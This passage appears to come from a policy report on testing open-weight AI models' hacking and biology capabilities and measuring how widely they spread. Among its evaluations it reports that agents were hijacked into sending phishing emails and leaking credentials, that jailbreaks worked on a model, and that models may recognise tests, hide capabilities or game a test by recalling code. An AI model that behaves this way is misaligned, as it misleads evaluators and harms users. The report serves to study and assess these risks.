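Testers estimating the worst case also have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts potential attackers for the same purpose. A model may help a small criminal gang a good deal even if it adds nothing for a state's hackers, who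 have better tools. Ordinary users can also run whatever a professional team publishes, so testers who assume an unskilled attacker could badly underestimate what that attacker will have in a few months.

Testers can compare an open model against baselines such as web search, older open models and closed models. For closed models, they must choose between the public version, whose safeguards block some requests, and a version with those safeguards switched off. An attacker usually has access only to the public version.

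### Kimi K3 as released

The clearest recent example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, when Moonshot could still have changed its plan.

To test exploit writing, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 vulnerabilities from after 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to build a complete attack from it. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash or reading and writing its memory at will. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target.

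Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. These scores include partial credit, so 32% does not mean that a third of the attacks worked. Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average. This doesn't show that Kimi K3 can never do it, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41.

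The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used to measure the lag. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

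Kimi K3's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. It scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the benchmark and got six steps further on the network. It offers no additional capability over the strongest closed models with their safeguards off, which is how the institutes tested them. But the public gets those models with the safeguards on, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. For most attackers, the relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and a closed model that may refuse to help, which the institutes did not measure. Kimi K3 could therefore be "significantly below the frontier" and still meaningfully increase what an ordinary criminal can do.

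The 8-point gap is uncertain. The institutes called the evaluation preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a different CAISI figure for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, 21.4 instead of 24, so reported scores for one model can differ by two or three points. The network result also favors Kimi K3, so it is fairly safe to say that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, but harder to say by how much.

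Kimi K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they reported no results for a modified version. Their assessment covers the model as Moonshot released it and does not establish how dangerous it could be in the worst case.

### Why ordinary tests give only a lower bound

Besides removing a model's safeguards, anyone who has the weights can train it further on a task, write better software around it, or let it work for longer. Let *a* stand for one particular way of using and modifying the model, and s(a) for the score it produces on a dangerous task. The worst-case capability for an attacker with budget B is then

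W(B) = the highest s(a) among all the ways *a* that cost no more than B

Testers can try only some of these ways, so the best result they find is a lower bound on W(B), apart from luck and errors in scoring. Testing the model exactly as released tries only one *a*, which is usually not the best one.

Simulated tampering, in which testers modify the model as an attacker would, gives a practical upper bound on its capabilities only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers they worry about. If a modified model scores 60%, someone with more time or better ideas may reach 70%. Tse and colleagues agree that standard tests give a lower bound, but they go too far in writing that simulated tampering provides an upper one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* raises the related concern that evaluations may be better at raising alarms than at providing assurance.

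The lower bound can be far below what a model can do after further training. In *CyberFactory* (2026), researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 further on security work. Its success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, rose from 29.6% to 58.1% with the same tools and the same one-hour limit per task. This moved it from almost 14 points behind GLM-5.2 to almost 15 points ahead. A government that had tested both models only as released would have worried more about GLM-5.2, even though Qwen 3.5 could be trained to surpass that model's score.

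Part of that gain may be specific to tasks that resemble the training material. Open models can also improve without any change to their weights. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on multi-step cybersecurity work. Some of the open models ran out of turns before finishing. When the researchers relaxed the turn limit, open models got the two highest scores. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) likewise found that the same GLM models solved more exploit-writing tasks with specialised agent software than with a general-purpose coding agent.

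Models also perform better with more computing time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models with different computing budgets on two simulated networks, one of them an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. A test with a fixed budget therefore doesn't show how much further a model could get with more computing.

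An attacker can also combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran open models on ten small break-in scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than the older GLM-5.1, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two together could do more than GLM-5.1 alone. I would not put much weight on the size of the effect, because it comes from one researcher's small private benchmark. But the principle that models can be more capable together is sound, and a programme that scores each release separately will miss that added capability.

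### OpenAI's test of its own worst case

OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b when it released the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They trained it with web browsing on biology tasks related to creating threats, and on hacking exercises that involve breaking into a prepared system to find hidden text. They then compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

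The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both domains, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level on its scale of dangerous capability. Gpt-oss may have added slightly to the biological capabilities available from other open models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The study has the design a government would want, including deliberate modification of the model and comparisons with both open and closed models. OpenAI's researchers knew the model and had plenty of computing power, so they were a reasonable stand-in for a well-resourced attacker. But the conclusion depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, and OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss. An outside institute could check the gpt-oss results fairly easily, since it can download the model and repeat the training.

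The result can also become outdated. Better agent software and training material written after August 2025 also work with the old weights, so a released model's worst-case capability can grow even if the model doesn't change. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer changes the training data, the architecture, the tools or the form of release. A government would also have to retest when other people make improvements after the developer has finished. Retesting can show when defenders need to act and keep the open-model baseline current for the next release, though it can't bring the weights back.

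### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation and risks to users

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

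One security problem CAISI found was agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as sorting email, and an attacker can try to take it over by feeding it malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials.

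Hijacking harms the model's own users, who have no reason to make the model more vulnerable, so the released version is the right one to test for this risk, rather than a worst-case version. The number of people exposed depends on how many businesses build agents on the model and how well they protect those agents.

The other problem was jailbreaking. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This difference matters when people use the models through a website, but much less for the decision to publish weights, because an attacker who can modify a model does not need to jailbreak it. A low rate would therefore have been weak evidence that an open release was safe, and the high rate mostly shows that misusing R1-0528 requires no skill.

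CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The risk here is influence through wide adoption, and the usual baselines for weapons or hacking don't apply. The evaluation followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well be right, but readers outside the United States have some reason to wait for another institute to repeat them.

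### Tests of network intrusion

In November 2026, WIRED reported an experiment in which an open-weight model came close to one of the most restricted closed models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had several models break into two simulated company networks. In the first, the model had to get into a corporate network through a public website, and in the harder second one, it had to compromise one company's network to reach another organisation's.

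OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model completed 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall figures as averages over the two tests. If these are simple averages, the DeepSeek model must have done slightly better than OpenAI's in the easier scenario, at about 78% against 75%, and scored lower overall because of the harder one.

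That pattern fits the other evidence better than the headline does. The open model keeps up on short attacks but falls behind when one break-in has to lead to the next. Nikil Ravi of Vals said that downloadable models are beginning to catch up with the best restricted ones. Only a month earlier, however, Barry had combined many tests and estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber. Two scenarios can't overturn that estimate, but they suggest that the lag is shorter for simpler intrusions.

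Irregular, the company that found GLM-5.3 breaking the rules of a test, measured a much wider gap between GLM-5.3 and models from OpenAI and Google. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. The scenarios were not identical, so the fractions are only roughly comparable.

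Other testers have found no gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison that the security firm A Security published on 23 November. The firm planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of a set of newly built web applications and gave each model the same 100 leads to follow. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once across three runs. The best of the five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%. But all the models ran in software the firm had built and started from leads it supplied, so the test left out much of the work of finding a way into a system.

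| Tester | Task | Open-weight result | Closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | 32-step simulated network | Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 attempts | Best two models completed 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Vals | Objectives in two simulated networks | DeepSeek, 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, 81% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attack scenarios | GLM-5.3, 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10; Gemini 4 Argon, 12 of 12 |
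| A Security | Planted flaws in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93%; GLM-5.3, 86% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% |

The scoring explains some of this. Vals and A Security counted separate objectives or flaws, while Irregular counted complete attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model that fails at any of them has to stop. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time completes the attack in about 10% of attempts (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10). At 98.5% per step, the figure is about 62%. Two models with similar success rates on single steps can therefore have very different success rates on whole attacks. Testers should report both rates, because a model that rarely completes an attack alone may still be enough for an attacker with a human expert who can get past the hard steps.

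### A laboratory trial in biology

Biology is harder to test because the last steps towards a weapon happen in a laboratory, and a model's answers to written questions do not show whether a person can carry out those steps. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If developers of open models face the same doubt, they cannot rely on such safeguards to last.

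A randomised trial can directly measure whether access to a model helps people complete a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices for laboratory tasks that modelled work with viruses. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

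These percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates, from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to about 6 points better. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models enabled a large share of novices to do this work, although some people had inferred from written benchmarks that they did. It does not rule out a near doubling of the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

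The other results leaned towards a small benefit. Participants with language models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6. It would therefore be wrong to report the lack of a significant difference in the main outcome as evidence of no effect.

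Even a small effect could matter for a catastrophic risk. If a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure from 6% to 9%, a trial of this size will almost certainly miss the increase, but in a large population it would mean many more people who can complete the procedure. Most of them would not want to hurt anyone, so the added danger depends on how many would, which the trial did not measure. The trial also did not show how much the models help trained biologists, who start much closer to success.

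The models' age matters just as much for release policy. CAISI rated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so by spring 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable in general as the ones the participants had used. If that similarity extends to biology, the trial offers some reassurance about open models from early 2026, at least in the form their developers released them. It offers very little about models released since. A government that cites the trial in 2027 as evidence that open models don't help novices would be relying on results from outdated models.

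### From benchmark success to real attacks

The cyber tests also don't measure real-world harm. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path to the target. From Kimi K3's single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. This conclusion is well supported, but it is narrower than a claim that the model can hack companies.

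Some evidence of open models' hacking ability comes from live networks. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month HackerOne contest in the summer of 2026. Contestants searched for vulnerabilities in the networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other organisations. The result shows that open models can do more than solve artificial puzzles. However, Tenzai's staff are professionals with their own software, and finding a flaw falls short of stealing data undetected.

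Attackers in the wild seem to get less out of the same models. In GuidePoint Security's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker, a consultant at the firm, said that many AI-generated exploits and malicious programs that researchers have found are not very good. He also said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. Both observations date from June 2026, within days of that model's release. Governments can infer little from poor attacks in June about what the same people will be able to do after a year of practice, especially since researchers mostly see the attacks that someone caught.

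A benchmark result is best read as evidence that one obstacle to causing harm has been removed. The amount of harm depends on the remaining obstacles, such as getting initial access and avoiding detection, and on whether anyone with a motive gets past them. Testing reports would be more useful to policymakers if they listed these obstacles next to the score.

### Models that recognise tests or break their rules

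A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous capability, the problem that Bengio and colleagues raised. A model may also look more capable than it is if it finds a shortcut. In one exercise run by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find vulnerabilities that the testers had planted in open-source programs. According to Realtid, code that the model had reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. Knowing the original program makes a planted change much easier to spot. Real attackers could use this ability because they also target well-known programs, but it would not carry over to software the model has never seen.

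Outside testers can examine an open-weight model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and can train it on a task to see whether a hidden ability appears. With a closed model, they depend on the developer for this access. Such training should make it harder for a model to perform below its ability, though I know of no guarantee that it always works. A government loses these options if it tests an open model only through the developer's website.

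### Hardware cost as a limit on attackers

Even if an open model is dangerous in the worst case, few people may be able to run it. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no attack involving Kimi K3 and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The same hackers were using DeepSeek, which is cheaper. TeamT5 could not always tell which model an attacker had used, so the absence of recorded Kimi K3 attacks is only weak evidence that hackers weren't using it.

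The barrier is lower than the price of the hardware suggests, because an attacker can rent computing power by the hour or use a company that already hosts the model. In the Vals experiment, an attempt with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars. Retraining a very large model is more expensive, but only one group has to do it.

Attackers may not need the largest models. CyberScoop reports that research by the security company XBOW found that a "middle class" of smaller models, including GLM-5.2, performs very strongly at many hacking tasks. Models that run on a consumer graphics card have tended to match the frontier within about a year, so the cost of hardware mostly delays attackers. Testers can estimate the delay by running the same dangerous tasks on the best models that fit on one graphics card, on one server and in a data centre, and reporting the three results separately.

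## Tracking how widely open models spread

Capability tests show what one person could do with an open-weight model. The total good or harm also depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. Nobody has a full count of users, because anyone can run a downloaded model without telling the developer. Governments must therefore rely on partial measures, such as downloads, modified versions, traffic on commercial services and company surveys, which can give very different results for the same model.

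### Why spread matters to release policy

Most harms and benefits of a model grow with the number of users. A model that attackers can easily hijack is a minor problem if a few hobbyists run it, but a serious one if it handles customer service for hundreds of companies. The savings from a cheap model grow in the same way. Catastrophic misuse is the main exception because one capable attacker may be enough, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous even if few people download it.

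How widely open models spread also shows how much a country depends on particular developers or on another country. Reuters (2026) reported in March that a US congressional advisory body saw the dominance of Chinese open models as a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". A company that has already downloaded an open model depends mainly on getting the next one. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) cites research which found that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) raises the possibility that Beijing will restrict foreign access to the strongest Chinese models. If it did, foreign users could keep running the models they had but would soon fall behind.

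A government considering a restriction also needs to know who would have to replace the model and how much that would cost. Blocking a model costs little if few companies use it, but could cost a great deal if thousands of products rely on it, even if a closed model can do the same work.

### Downloads and what they miss

Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform, adds to a model's download count whenever a computer requests certain of its files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that the count measures activity, not the number of people using the model. One user can download a model many times, and so can an automated program that fetches it whenever a programmer changes some code. Some file formats also cause double counting.

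Other errors make the count too low. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, and cloud services often keep their own copies. Downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Qwen had more than three times as many downloads as Google and Meta combined. Alibaba claimed over 3 billion. Fortune (2026) took this as the total for the past six months, while eWeek took it as the total across all platforms since the models first appeared. A government that collects such figures should insist on knowing which period and platforms they cover.

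Governments can learn very little from total downloads about the spread of the models that worry them most, because most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the platform's August figures. Nearly all the open models closest to the frontier have more than 100 billion parameters.

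Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, propose a measure that corrects for size. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads after t days / the tenth-highest count that models in its size class had reached after t days

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads after a week. The tenth-highest count in its class was 24,000, so its RAM was about 7. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a RAM of 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so it was spreading exceptionally fast for its size and kept doing so. MiniMax M2.1's RAM fell from about 4 after a week to 0.8 after three months.

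A monitoring programme could use this measure to decide which new releases to test in depth. It would need to score each model several times, though, because some start slowly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 1.6 after a week and 9.6 after three months. Automated requests also distort the measure, as they do the download counts it is based on.

### Chinese and American shares

Estimates of Chinese developers' share of downloads range from 17% to 56%. The lowest comes from Stanford researchers, whose analysis is described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Hugging Face's spring report gives 41%, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* adds the period covered and the American share. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) looked only at recently uploaded models, and Lambert and Brand followed about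 1,500 prominent language models.

| Study | Downloads covered | Period | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, via The Decoder | All models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, via DonanımHaber | Large language models | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Praas and colleagues | Recent models, up to a year after release | 2025 | Over 45% | Not given |
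| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

Much of the difference comes from models with no clear nationality. About half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models from individuals or scattered groups, and a study that includes these in the total gives every country a smaller share. The ratio of Chinese to American downloads varies less, from 1.08 in the Stanford analysis to 1.12 in Hugging Face's and 1.6 in Lambert and Brand's.

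The last of these ratios needs some caution because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older download data but not from the data they collected from August 2025 onwards. This change of method falls almost exactly when Chinese models overtook American ones in their chart, and it may exaggerate the growth since then. Chinese models probably did overtake American ones, because the figures for modified models and for usage show the same shift.

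The models without a country also matter because independent developers account for a growing share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an academic study of Hugging Face's download history by Longpre and colleagues, found that companies' share fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39% over the same period. Many of these developers compress or adapt a company's model and upload the result under their own names, so a government has to trace those copies back to the original to find out whose technology people are using.

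### Family trees of derivatives

A derivative is a modified version of a released model. When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can add a tag that names the parent model, and the platform uses these tags to draw a family tree. The number of derivatives is a better sign of serious use than the number of downloads, because people usually have a reason for making a derivative and put some effort into it.

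By August 2026 the platform had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The Qwen count was 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models, and users were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. This increase is roughly consistent with the daily rate.

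Alibaba counted over 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August. Hugging Face had counted 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Lambert and Brand use a stricter count, which excludes models with five or fewer downloads and versions that only repackage a model to run on a home computer. This is a sensible measure of how many developers build on a model, but a government worried about misuse would want to include the repackaged versions, since they bring the model to people who could not otherwise run it.

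Automated uploads are making the counts harder to interpret. In September 2026, AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, based on the identifiers their software sends. Spam had already distorted Lambert and Brand's figures for June 2024, despite their filter. Counting derivatives that other people download would be more reliable than counting uploads.

Family trees can also correct a misleading national total. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted versions of Chinese models. A table sorted by the uploader's country would list them all as American.

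However, the tree includes only models that people upload and label truthfully. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), the company disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. Customers used Composer 2 as a closed product, so a derivative with many commercial users could be missing from the public record. Such gaps also make it harder to trace a misused model to its source.

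### Tokens through routing services

A routing service lets programmers send requests to many models through one account. OpenRouter, the largest public source of usage data from these services, counts the tokens each model processes. Token counts measure use more directly than download counts do, because a downloaded model may never be used.

The two measures can give opposite impressions. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero that August, when Llama was still the most downloaded family. This is partly because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, took 27% of the tokens within about a month of its release, without a matching number of downloads. Programmers could use it through OpenRouter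 as soon as a provider hosted it, and very few needed the weights.

In August 2026, American users of OpenRouter sent 60% of their token requests to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report cited by Uren (2026) in Lawfare. Worldwide, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August, or just under half, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*.

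The share is lower on Vercel, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a single request can use a handful of tokens or hundreds of thousands. The services also have different customers. People choose a router partly to switch to cheaper models, while a company that has settled on OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly. OpenRouter's 60% is therefore a poor estimate of open models' share of all American AI use.

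Open models' share of tokens is an even poorer estimate of their share of spending. According to the House report, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every closed-model token cost 30 times as much as an open-model token, open models with 60% of the tokens would earn less than 5% of the money. At ten times the price, they would earn about 13%. The real figure depends on which models people choose. A government that wants to know how a restriction would affect the economy should ask for data on both tokens and spending.

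### Sales, surveys and hardware

Cloud companies and inference providers know more than anyone else about commercial use of open models. They can count the customers, tokens and revenue for each model they host, and leave out their own automated tests. They can't see how other companies use models on their own machines. Routers forward each request to a provider, so a government that added a router's figures to the providers' would count some requests twice.

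Providers usually treat these numbers as commercial secrets. Alibaba has said it intends to charge the heaviest users of its open models. If it does, it will need a way to measure how much those users run the models, which could produce usage data that no outside body has.

Surveys can cover private use, since a company can report running a model on its own servers. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified Hugging Face accounts by March 2026, but an account doesn't show whether the company uses an open model for anything important. A useful survey would ask which model families a company uses, for which tasks, where it runs them, and how long it would need to replace them. Companies can also give wrong answers unknowingly. For example, one whose programmers used Composer 2 before Anysphere's disclosure would probably have reported no use of Chinese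 models.

Hardware sets an upper limit on how many people can run the largest models. The memory that a model's weights need is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. The largest Chinese open model from the first seven months of 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters and needs about 1,390 gigabytes at the same precision. Holding it would take at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the working memory it uses while running.

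Multiplying the number of suitable machines by their speed gives an upper limit on the tokens open models could process. Actual use is far lower, because the same chips also train models and run closed ones. The limit also shifts, because better compression lets the same chips run larger models and people can rent chips in another country. Hardware counts are therefore more useful for ruling out very high estimates than for estimating actual use.

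### The House investigation of Chinese open models

Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, produced the most detailed official account of who uses open models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation on 29 April 2026 into what the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) calls the growing adoption of Chinese models. They published their report in November.

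The committees first wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb. They asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, and invited the responsible staff to a briefing. In July they sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash, saying that the investigation should "establish the factual record" for federal policy, according to EIN Presswire. The companies responded with written submissions, documents and in-person briefings.

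Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility". Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DoorDash said it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards.

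Anysphere was the most dependent of the three, because it had built its main product on Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had bought Anysphere in August, so Anysphere may have an alternative that most companies lack. Its plan is therefore weak evidence that others could switch cheaply.

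All three companies said they choose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The case studies therefore help in estimating what companies would lose under a restriction, because they identify what a replacement would have to offer. They can't show how common such use is, because Airbnb and Anysphere were already publicly known to use Chinese models when the committees wrote to them, and three technology companies would be a tiny sample even if the committees had picked them at random. The finding that Chinese models are "widely used" across the American economy has to rest on other evidence, such as the OpenRouter figure.

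The committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because many companies run them privately. The warning is right about the amount of use, but router data could either understate or overstate the models' share. Suppose routers carry 100 million requests, of which 60 million go to open models. Companies send another 100 million to open models on their own servers and buy 400 million directly from closed developers. Open models then handle 160 million requests instead of 60 million, but their share is 27% instead of 60%. Without figures for direct purchases from closed developers, nobody can tell whether 60% is too low or too high.

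The committees also did not estimate what it costs companies to run the models themselves. The thirtyfold price difference applies to access through an API, but a company that runs its own model has to pay for hardware, electricity and staff. For a company with few requests, this can easily cost more than using an API.

Uren's main criticism is that the security claims are "a bit handwavy". The committees wrote that the risks are increasing as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. He thinks companies should prepare for such problems anyway, and that DoorDash's answers suggest some already do. He considers dependence on China the more serious risk.

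The criticism is fair. Hidden flaws can't be ruled out in American models either, so that alone can't justify treating Chinese ones differently. The committees could argue that the Chinese government has a motive to plant flaws and legal power over the developers, which is a reasonable ground for extra caution in sensitive systems. But that argument is about intentions, which a survey of three customers can't test. Measurements such as CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack are better evidence of the danger to a company that uses them.

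The report nevertheless made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The committees also wanted a national programme to support American open-weight models. They acknowledged that it is hard to track how widely Chinese models are used, which means they could not say how many organisations a wider ban would affect.

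### California's proposal for usage reports

A year earlier, an expert group convened by California's governor had suggested in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that platforms hosting models for download and companies running them for customers regularly publish usage figures, to close part of this gap. These companies already hold much of the data, so publishing it would cost less than a new investigation every time a legislature wants the information.

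The risk to privacy depends on the level of detail. Monthly token totals for each model reveal almost nothing about individuals. A breakdown by country, industry and task would be much more useful for policy, but if only one hospital group in a region uses a certain model, the breakdown could reveal what the group uses it for. Statistical offices deal with the same problem in business surveys by combining small categories or leaving them out. None of the figures would require a provider to publish, or even read, what customers typed.

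The commercial objection is harder to answer. Competitors could see from figures on each model's usage which products are growing and which hosts are losing customers. A small host with two or three big clients would reveal more about its business than a large cloud company would. Delaying publication by a few months would help. The government could also receive the detailed figures in confidence and publish only totals, but then outsiders could not check the details.

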